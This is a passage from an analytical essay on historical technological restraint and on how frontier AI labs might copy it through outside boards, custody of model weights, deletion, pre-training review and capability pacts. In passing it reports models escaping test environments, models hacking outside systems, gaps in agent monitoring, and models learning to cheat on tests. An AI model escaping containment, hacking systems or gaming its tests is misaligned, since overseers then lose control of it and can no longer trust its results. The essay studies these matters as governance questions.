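4. **Internal opposition:** the organization's own interests and habits were against it.
5. **Outside control:** somebody else controlled the money or had to give permission.

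The table includes four organizations that did not hold back, because almost any explanation would seem to fit if it listed only those that did. "Yes" means the condition was clearly present. The entries are judgements, and a historian of any one case might well change a few of them.

| Case | Low value | Retaliation | Norm | Internal opposition | Outside control | Held back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
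| Fission papers, Paris, 1939 | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Fission papers, United States, 1940 | No | No | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
| German nerve gas, 1943–45 | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |
| Japanese gas in China | No | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Nuclear weapons in war since 1945 | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| American germ weapons, 1969 | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
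| Soviet germ weapons after 1972 | Partly | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| GCHQ's public-key encryption | Yes | No | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| Paused virus projects, 2014–17 | No | No | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Face search, Google and Facebook | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Face search, Clearview | No | No | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |

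The list leaves out an obvious motive for secrecy, which is to keep a method from an enemy. Szilard wanted silence about fission for this reason. But he wanted it just as much in 1939, when the attempt at secrecy failed, so the motive alone can't explain why the 1940 attempt succeeded.

### Cases that separate the explanations

Japan's army used gas only against an enemy that could not reply with it. This favours retaliation over both internal opposition and a norm.

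Fear of retaliation does not explain why the United States gave up germ weapons, because a government that feared Soviet germs would have had a reason to keep its own. The weapons' low value to a country with nuclear weapons explains the decision much better, but the Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons and still expanded its programme. Outsiders reviewed the American programme but not the Soviet one, so a weapon's low value may lead to restraint only if someone without a stake in the programme can point it out.

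Google and Clearview faced similar laws and public opinion, but only Google had other products that a scandal could hurt. Public disapproval may still have influenced Google, but only by threatening its business, so the effect of social norms is hard to separate from that of self-interest.

Comparing the two attempts at fission secrecy is of limited use, because both the review committee and the war could have made physicists more willing to wait in 1940. The 2014 funding pause is a better test of outside control, because the researchers wanted to continue and there was no war to change their minds. By the definition used here, though, those researchers showed little restraint, because officials who were not doing the research made the choice by withdrawing its funding.

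The history of nuclear weapons is poor evidence for choosing between the explanations. The United States fought in Korea and Vietnam without using nuclear weapons, against enemies that had none, which suggests a norm against their use. But the Soviet Union supported those enemies and did have nuclear weapons, so fear of retaliation could also explain the restraint.

### Do organizations give up only what they do not want?

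A sceptic can say that every apparent case of restraint involves something the organization didn't really want. Drago's *Technocalvinism* quotes a related argument from Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. Mechanize thinks governments were able to restrict nuclear power because coal, oil and gas were adequate substitutes. It argues that efforts to prevent a technology's development will fail when the technology offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages", although governments may delay it or regulate its use.

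Drago replies that nobody could prove this wrong. If people develop a technology, Mechanize can call it decisive, and if they abandon it, Mechanize can say it must not have been decisive. The sceptic's claim has the same weakness unless there is evidence of what people wanted that doesn't depend on the outcome. The best evidence is what they requested, paid for and planned before the decision.

On that test, Nixon's decision to renounce germ weapons supports the sceptic. Hardly anyone in the government wanted them, and he kept the chemical stockpile, which his defence secretary did want. His later decision to renounce toxins went against what parts of the Pentagon had asked for, but the country gave up little by it.

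Nerve gas is a harder case for the sceptic to explain. The General Staff's requests and Hitler's refusal to let the factories stop production are good evidence that Germany wanted to have the gas. The evidence that its leaders wanted to use it is weaker and comes largely from Speer.

The sceptic could answer that Germany did not want a gas war it expected to lose. That is probably true, but it changes the claim. "What they do not want" now means whatever would leave them worse off after everything is counted, and hardly any deliberate decision could contradict a claim that broad. It is more useful to ask whether the weapon offered a gain before its holder counted the enemy's response. Tabun very likely did against crowded Allied beaches in 1944, so the case is still evidence that fear can keep a valuable weapon out of use. It doesn't show an organization making a sacrifice for other people,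 and it doesn't contradict Mechanize, since Germany did develop the gas.

Face recognition is a less clear case of companies giving up something valuable. Clearview's hundreds of police customers show there was demand, but a business worth having for a start-up can be trivial for Google, and neither Google nor Facebook has published an estimate of what it gave up. Facebook kept suggesting names for friends in photos while users in Illinois were suing over that feature, so legal risk alone did not always stop it. It may have held back from identifying strangers because it valued that less or because it expected a worse reaction, and the known facts fit both explanations.

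The delays of 2026 are better evidence against the sceptic, because OpenAI clearly wanted to sell a model it had scheduled for October. But most of those delays lasted only weeks, and even the model that OpenAI cancelled had successors on the way. The cases therefore fit fairly well with a weaker version of the sceptic's claim, that organizations seldom go without something valuable for long unless somebody else can stop them or penalize them for using it.

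### Maas's long list

Three research projects have compared cases of this kind, and they come to rather different conclusions about how common restraint is.

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, is the most optimistic. Maas has listed about 160 candidate cases of technological delay, restraint or abandonment and subjectively rated how strong the restraint was, though many of the cases still need proper investigation. The essay in Verfassungsblog describes some of them. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb of ten gigatons, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and nobody built it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up on "death dust", a weapon that would have spread radioactive material. In England, investors neglected mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.

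Maas finds that governments dropped technologies for many reasons, including cost, infighting and diplomatic bargaining. The decision seemed to reflect real concern about risks, treaties, reputation or public pressure in only "a few cases". Maas still concludes that the record of restraint is better than one would expect from rational self-interest.

That conclusion is hard to support from such a mixed list. Some of the delays were not choices. Weavers did without the flying shuttle for about five thousand years because nobody had thought of it. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to buyers who saw petrol cars as more masculine, but the poor range of early batteries seems a simpler explanation. It is hard to think of a target that would have needed Teller's bomb. The list is a good place to look for cases of restraint, but its length is a poor guide to how many there are.

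### Three temptations

AI Impacts has a much stricter definition, which counts only technologies that somebody gave up because of harm to others. Its researchers look for candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading related work, and then choose a promising one to study, according to the AI Impacts description of the method. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three investigated cases:

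| Technology | Estimated value forgone | What stood in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering, which would cool the planet artificially | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local protest grew into national politics |
| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | $1–10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives, for covid | Ethics boards were reluctant to approve them |

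These figures are rough. Korzekwa, writing about the same research, estimates that forgoing nuclear power costs tens of billions of dollars a year in some cases.

Korzekwa concludes that norms can hold back a valuable technology, especially when regulators enforce them. This is partly because regulators are blamed for approving something harmful but get little credit for approving something good. A norm can also depend on very few people. Climate scientists largely avoided researching geoengineering until 2006, when Paul Crutzen, a prominent colleague, published a paper on it. Within two years the number of papers on the subject had grown more than twentyfold.

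The project's definition partly determines this result. It excludes anyone who held back for fear of being attacked, so retaliation could not have emerged as the main explanation. The project also lists nuclear, chemical and biological weapons only as plausible cases it has not investigated. Its findings therefore apply best to civilian technologies, where a regulator or an ethics board can refuse permission.

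### RAND's four technologies

In the RAND study, Vermeer compared nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He chose them mainly because influential people were already proposing them as models for governing AI, and also because they differ from each other. He asked whether the rules for each technology worked, which is a broader question than whether anyone showed restraint.

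Restraint has a mixed record. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only ten have acquired them, and South Africa later dismantled its own. Biologists observed the pause of 1974. Scientists later called for a similar pause on editing the genes of human embryos, but a researcher in China went ahead and in 2018 announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies. Other researchers knew about his work and did not stop it. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

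Vermeer found that rules work better when people still agree on the norms behind them and when there is something physical to control. Inspectors can track uranium, for example, but have no comparable way to track an encryption method. He also stressed cooperation between governments and the private sector. Of the five explanations, his study mostly supports outside control, backed by a norm.

### How often does restraint occur?

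Maas thinks restraint is more common than people remember. Korzekwa doubts that even the three AI Impacts cases show strong resistance to temptation. Vermeer reports successes and failures without estimating a rate. Much of the disagreement comes from counting different things. Maas could count a nuclear-powered aircraft that an air force cancelled over cost and safety, but AI Impacts would exclude it if it endangered only the air force's own people.

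None of the three can give a rate of restraint, since nobody knows how many times an organization could have used a dangerous capability. The closest figure comes from combining two of their counts. Maas reports that states undertook or considered 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes, and ten states acquired the bomb. Assuming one programme per state, roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the programmes ended without a bomb. That still isn't a rate of restraint, because some governments only considered a programme and others had little choice about stopping. Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, and the United States put heavy pressure on Taiwan and South Korea.

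### The selection problem

Failed secrets leave plenty of evidence, such as defectors' memoirs, committee hearings and documents collected by prosecutors. An abandoned project may leave only a line in an old budget. A secret that everyone keeps leaves nothing for an outsider to find. The public would probably not know about GCHQ's encryption if the agency had not chosen to announce it.

These gaps distort the record in different ways. Secrecy looks less reliable than it is because leaks are easier to study than secrets that held, and restraint looks rarer than it is because abandoned projects are easy to miss. Researchers who collect examples of restraint make it look more common than it is, since they have less reason to record the many times someone built a dangerous thing without hesitation. Nobody knows how large these errors are, so we can't assume they cancel out.

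Secrecy can even cause an organization to lose the knowledge it is protecting. *Technically Lost*, an essay in Maas's later series on the history of technology, describes Fogbank, a highly classified material in American nuclear warheads. The people responsible for Fogbank lost the method of making it, and engineers had to work it out again in the early 2000s. If a government abandoned a secret weapon and then forgot it in the same way, historians would not know to look for it.

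Another essay in the series, *No True Scotland*, borrows an image from historian Benjamin Breen. In the second century, the Kushan empire built wooden towers in what is now Peshawar that were taller than almost anything in Rome. Lightning burned them down, while stone buildings elsewhere survived and shaped the history that people know. The essay concludes that researchers should admit unfamiliar cases as evidence instead of finding reasons to exclude them.

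The selection of cases here is also skewed toward famous ones. The fission story is well known because the bomb worked, and the 1969 decision is well documented because the American government declassified its minutes. Germany destroyed many of the corresponding records on gas. An unpublicized decision by a chemical company in the 1950s might be more typical than any of these cases.

### A better sample

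A better study would choose its cases before looking at how they turned out. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* comes closer because it selects cases in which scientists weighed a catastrophic risk, whatever they then decided. In two of its five cases, physicists in the 1940s calculated whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere, and scientists in 1999 assessed whether a particle collider could destroy the Earth. Both groups concluded that the danger was negligible, and the work went ahead.

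In the other three cases, experts disagreed about the risk and some of them called for a pause. The biologists of 1974 got one, but astronomers who worried about sending messages to extraterrestrials did not, and neither had AI researchers when the article appeared in late 2023. One pause in five cases is less encouraging than a list of only successes, though five cases are far too few to estimate a rate and are only the ones the author could find.

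For nuclear weapons, researchers could list every state that had the industry to build a bomb, including those whose governments never showed any interest, and record for each year whether it tried. They could judge each government's motives from documents written before its decision, since officials often give better-sounding reasons afterwards. Some of these states are still holding back, so researchers would need the statistical methods that the RAND study of software flaws used for flaws that were still secret.

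American secrecy orders on inventions would make another useful sample, because patent officials keep a list of them that doesn't depend on how well known the cases are. Researchers could pick lifted orders at random and find out what the inventors and agencies did with each invention. They could include orders still in force only if an agency let someone with a security clearance draw the sample and publish the totals without the details.

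## Could frontier AI labs copy these arrangements?

Labs could copy the form of nearly all these arrangements and have started copying several. The hardest part to copy would be an outsider's power to stop the work. Truman could refuse to give the generals a bomb, and the White House could cut off funding for a virus experiment. Most outsiders whom labs have let in so far can look at the work and report on it but can't stop it.

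| Arrangement | Earlier example | Equivalent in a lab |
|---|---|---|
| A decision-maker outside the unit that owns the capability | The 1969 review of American germ weapons | A board or trust that overrules managers |
| Custody apart from authority to use | Civilian custody of the first atomic bombs | One group holds the weights, another decides when to run them |
| Destruction of stocks | The burning of germ agents after 1969 | Deleting the weights |
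| Independent review before work starts | American rules on virus research | Outsiders approve a training run |
| Compartmentation and vetting | The Manhattan Project | Staff know only part of how a model is made |
| A pact among rivals | Szilard's plan of 1939 | Labs agree on a limit to capability |

### Who can overrule a lab's managers?

The Joint Chiefs lost the argument over germ weapons partly because people outside the army wrote the review. Anthropic has tried to give outsiders a say in how it is run. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before the company sold shares to the public, describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose trustees have no financial interest in the business. The trust holds one special share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the board.

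The seven co-founders hold another single share through their own company. That share carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on almost everything else, including the choice of the remaining directors. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, its votes follow the split among public shareholders if most of the founders can't agree. The share lapses if fewer than three founders remain in the holding company for 90 days. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their Anthropic equity, and can do so without losing a say in how these votes are cast.

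Outsiders can't easily tell who would win if the trust and the founders disagreed about a dangerous model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Employees get their own class of share, which votes only on limited matters. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described these votes as tie-breakers. The LessWrong writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, examined the company's charter shortly before the S-1 filing and found no way for other shareholders to override the trust. Any such mechanism would have to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic has not published. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an early account by people who worked on the design, describes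 a check of this kind that requires a supermajority of stockholders, which grows larger over time.

The trust's power also works slowly, because trustees choose directors, who oversee managers, who decide whether a training run continues. Most boards learn about the business mainly from the managers they oversee. In October four of the five trustee seats were filled, by the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks this group looks suited to good governance, not to AI safety. That would matter less if somebody independent briefed the trustees. Nixon was not a microbiologist, but a panel of scientists who didn't work for the army advised him.

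Anthropic may have found suitable people in outside evaluators. In September Dario Amodei, its chief executive, proposed that every frontier lab give such evaluators ongoing "employee-like access". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wants them to check whether a lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine training processes as well as finished models. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to the plan and had begun working with such evaluators by November. The evaluators learn a great deal but have no power to stop anything. If they reported directly to the trustees, who have power but may learn little beyond what management tells them, Anthropic would come closer to the arrangement Nixon had in 1969.

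At OpenAI, the nonprofit foundation that controls the company has a safety committee that can halt a release, under terms that Delaware's attorney general set out in October 2025. This power is more direct than choosing directors, but it doesn't cover internal testing, which is when the Hugging Face break-in happened. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

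Investors could weaken either arrangement without winning a vote. Anthropic's public shareholders can't outvote the founders, but a falling share price makes it harder to raise money and to pay staff in stock. Mowshowitz puts the company's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. He also interprets its S-1 filing to mean that the core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Amodei had written weeks earlier that this process should be pursued "very carefully, if at all". Anthropic does warn investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in the filing, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Sam Altman seems to see the same pressure. He said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", though it was reportedly seeking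 at least $30 billion from private investors at the time.

### Custody of the weights

A lab could let one group hold the weights and another decide when to run them. Some of this already exists. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it began to require two people to authorise access to weights, much as the Air Force requires two people near a missile. It also limited how fast data could leave the systems that store the weights, so a thief would need a long time to copy such large files. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Google own many of the computers that run Anthropic's models, so physical custody is partly outside the lab. But Lichtenberg lists both companies among the holders of Anthropic's non-voting stock, and they are a weak check on the use of the models because they profit from it.

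The best barrier of the early nuclear years was to keep the nuclear capsule in a different country from the rest of the bomb. A lab can't keep a model's weights apart from its computers if staff use the model all day, because the computers need the weights in memory. It could do so with a model it has decided to withhold. Delay would also matter less to the lab than to an air force, which needed weapons that would always work on command to deter an attack. Being able to start a withheld model within minutes makes hardly anybody safer, so its custodians could take a week over every request and lose little besides convenience and revenue.

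Custody also has to keep thieves out. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* grades a lab's security by the strongest attacker it could probably stop:

1. Amateurs.
2. Professional hackers looking for an easy target.
3. Criminal gangs and the lab's own employees.
4. Ordinary operations by leading state hacking agencies.
5. Top-priority operations by the most capable of those agencies.

RAND wrote in 2024 that protection against the most capable attackers would need much more investment over several years. The intrusions reported since then don't show how close the labs are to that level of protection. In October 2026 a security start-up called Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours, through another company's software, and had reached salary records and internal messages. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems*,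 Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion but said that no weights, source code or conversations were exposed. This is mildly reassuring about the weights, but Cathedral is not a state hacking agency, and internal messages probably contain some of a lab's undocumented methods.

Unlike nuclear custodians, AI labs have to guard against what they hold getting out on its own, because several models have already found ways out of their test environments. METR reported in October that OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents had gaps.

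### Deleting a model

Deleting a model's weights is the obvious counterpart to burning a stockpile. It is much cheaper but achieves less. When the United States closed its germ weapons plant at Pine Bluff, General Wheeler expected reopening it to take two to three years. A lab that deletes a model but keeps its data, code and staff could recreate the model much sooner.

Training recent Claude models took less computing than many people assumed. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心, quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and often far fewer. 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a 2022 design, could perform 10²⁶ operations in about a month running at 40 per cent of their top speed.

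Outsiders would also struggle to confirm that a lab had deleted every copy of a model. A model made up of a trillion numbers, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on one ordinary hard drive. That makes it easier to copy than the CIA's shellfish toxin, which would have required a laboratory to reproduce and still stayed in a storeroom for five years after a presidential order to destroy such toxins.

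In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it releases, and of models it uses heavily inside the company, for as long as the company exists. Its reasons included research on old models and the possibility that models have interests of their own, and had nothing to do with weapons. Still, a lab that has made this promise can't easily give up a capability by deleting the model that has it.

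### Reviewing a training run before it starts

American rules on virus research require a decision before the experiment begins. No frontier lab is known to need an outsider's permission to start training. Amodei's evaluators are the closest equivalent, because they look at models during training.

AI labs can predict the results of their work a little better than biologists, who complain that they can't predict what an experiment will produce. In the two main stages of training, a model learns to predict text (pretraining) and then to do tasks (reinforcement learning). In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, notes that the error in pretraining can be used to forecast how strong the model will be when pretraining ends. A reviewer could therefore see a forecast before approving a large run, although it wouldn't cover what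 the model learns in reinforcement learning. OpenAI didn't find out that GPT-6 Astra might have reached the company's "critical" level of hacking ability until the model already existed.

The purpose of the work is harder to review. A committee can refuse a virologist's experiment without much harm to the rest of biology, but a training run produces a single model that finds software flaws, proves theorems and answers customers' letters. Blocking the run would prevent all of these uses, so reviewers would face enormous pressure to approve it. That is why labs have mostly trained the model first and then limited what it will do for which users, as Anthropic did with Mythos and Fable.

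Reviews would also have to be quick. Anthropic has disclosed three unreleased models dated August, September and November 2026, 机器之心 reports. If a review had taken the 90 days that the government gives itself to review virus research, the August model might still have been under review when the September one was finished. Reviewers would need to know that a training run is planned, too. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so by McCandlish's figures some very strong models could fall below the line, unless later training pushes them over it.

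Amodei now wants a law, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lays out a framework with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, "speed limits" to prevent AI from improving itself without restraint, and a slower pace at the frontier generally. A law could give reviewers power that a lab's invitation doesn't. A lab that follows the framework voluntarily can also stop following it.

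### Compartmentation when staff can leave

Labs keep some secrets from their own employees. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had restricted who could work on, or even discuss, certain new algorithms. But the Manhattan Project had wartime discipline, and GCHQ's mathematicians had careers that never depended on outside recognition. An AI researcher in California can usually move to a competitor, because the state does not enforce most agreements that forbid it. Trade-secret law stops the researcher from taking documents but does little about what he or she remembers.

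When candidates join Anthropic because of a safety practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that rivals almost always become more interested in the practice after a few such conversations. If labs compartmented their work as tightly as the Manhattan Project did, they would slow the spread of good practices along with dangerous ones.

These arrangements could also hide trouble from the people most likely to object. Biopreparat was so compartmentalized that many employees didn't know they were working on weapons. Employees at AI labs have been able to raise concerns internally and talk to reporters because they knew what the models were doing. A safer version would restrict the training recipe to a few people and let many more see the incident reports.

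Vetting can catch some insiders, though probably fewer than its supporters hope. In October the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. TechSpot reported that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its weights, and the engineer has pleaded not guilty. Strict vetting can also exclude experts, as it did in 1940, when Briggs kept Szilard and Fermi out of a meeting about their own subject because they were foreigners. A large share of the researchers at American AI labs were also born abroad.

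### A pact on capability limits

On 30 November 2026 Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that labs agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman did not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Szilard's friends, by contrast, had worked out who would send which papers where.

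A week before, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested measuring models by perplexity (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step. If a model always gives the word that comes next a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. The pretraining loss that Kaplan discusses is the natural logarithm of perplexity, or about 2.1 in this example. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would be a floor that labs promise not to go below until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

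Pachocki also published OpenAI's own scores. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him admitting that this gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. On 4 December Kaplan replied with Anthropic's figures and offered to work on shared measures. This is a better start than in 1939, when the first cable from New York got a refusal from Paris.

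Kaplan did not accept perplexity as a sufficient limit, however. It misses much of what makes a model capable, a lab could easily game it, and it would push labs towards more reinforcement learning. To game it, a lab might only need to leave the kind of text used in the test out of its training data. The push towards reinforcement learning is more worrying, because models learn to cheat on their tests at that stage and labs' own employees trust those methods least.

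Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives a rough estimate of how much a perplexity limit would slow progress. It compares open-weight models that had similar perplexity but came out at different times. Their general ability rose about 52 per cent as fast as that of the best open-weight models, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. If closed models behave the same way, progress that now takes a year would take a little under two years with perplexity frozen, and possibly as little as 16 months. Labs facing a limit would presumably put more effort into everything it didn't cover, which would shrink the delay further. Ivanov is unsure whether the result carries over at all.

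On 29 September six rivals (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia) signed a one-page White House accord, which President Trump called "morally binding". Basu reports that it calls for four levels of checks on each company, including outside evaluators and oversight by an independent board. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and Amodei called it only "a start". The companies made promises about how they will supervise themselves but did not agree on a stopping point.

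A pact with real limits would face the problem Joliot raised, because everyone capable of the work would have to join. Anthropic will admit evaluators even if other labs don't, but by Mowshowitz's reading it won't slow down unless the whole industry does. OpenAI says its pause in September came "at a real competitive cost". Chinese labs are only months behind, and none of them signed the accord. Competition law is another obstacle, because an agreement among competitors to hold back better products looks a lot like a cartel. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Defectors would also be harder to notice than among American physicists in 1940, when a forbidden paper would have appeared in print.

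### The objection about concentrated power

If these arrangements worked, only a handful of companies would have the strongest models, and they would keep using them. A lab that uses a model it doesn't sell to help build the next one may pull further ahead each time, and outsiders would have trouble seeing the gap. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's internal model from November scores well above the best one it sells.

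Many people find this more frightening than a release. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial racing is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially when Amodei, who proposes slowing down, runs the leading company. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, grants that the founders' share could protect long-term research from impatient investors, but the share also lets a small group decide who may use the models and for what. Altman has warned of a future in which a few companies or people control AI and nobody else has a say, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). His company, OpenAI, argues in *built for broad benefit* that the world is safer when power is widely distributed.

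One reply is that selling access doesn't spread power very far. A customer gets answers, while the lab keeps the weights, writes the rules and can cut the customer off. OpenAI also makes its money from selling access, so it has a financial interest in the argument. Publishing the weights would spread power further, but it would also make the same hacking tool available to criminals, and nobody could take it back.

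A lab could also stop using the model, as OpenAI did for a while with its long-running model. This answers most of the objection, since an unused model gives its owner little advantage. But the lab would give up more than it would under the other options, and Amodei's theory gives labs a reason to resist doing so. He thinks a company has more influence on others' safety habits when it is in the lead, though he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field.

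Others would give the decision to a public body. Congress did this with the atomic bomb in 1946, when it gave custody to a civilian agency and the armed forces had to ask for access. But those rules never restrained the president, and an AI equivalent would leave power just as concentrated, in a government instead of a lab. The objection therefore applies most strongly to labs that withhold a model from the public but use it freely themselves, which is roughly what they do now, and much less to a lab that accepts outside control of its internal use.

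### Would a government allow restraint?

Anthropic has already tried to limit how its own government uses its AI. It sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

The courts have disagreed about this. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation, two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*. The Next Web reported that Anthropic asked the full court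 on 13 October to rehear the case. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

That reasoning could apply well beyond the two uses in dispute. Filters, monitoring and the power to withdraw a model all require the lab to keep some control over the model after a customer starts using it. If a court treats that control as a threat, a lab that builds better safeguards becomes a less acceptable supplier.

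So far the administration seems to mind much less when a lab keeps a model from the public than when it limits how the armed forces may use it. Amodei signed the White House accord four days after the appeals court ruled against his company, and Trump praised the signers' "tremendous self-policing".

A lab would find it harder to withhold a powerful hacking model from everyone, including the government. The Defense Production Act lets a president require companies to put government orders first, though it is unclear whether a court would allow this for a model the lab doesn't sell. The government might not need to compel the lab. In the 1970s IBM agreed with the NSA to keep secret a method it had for attacking ciphers, and the NSA remained free to use it. A lab and a government could reach a similar agreement about a model, and the public might not learn of it for years.
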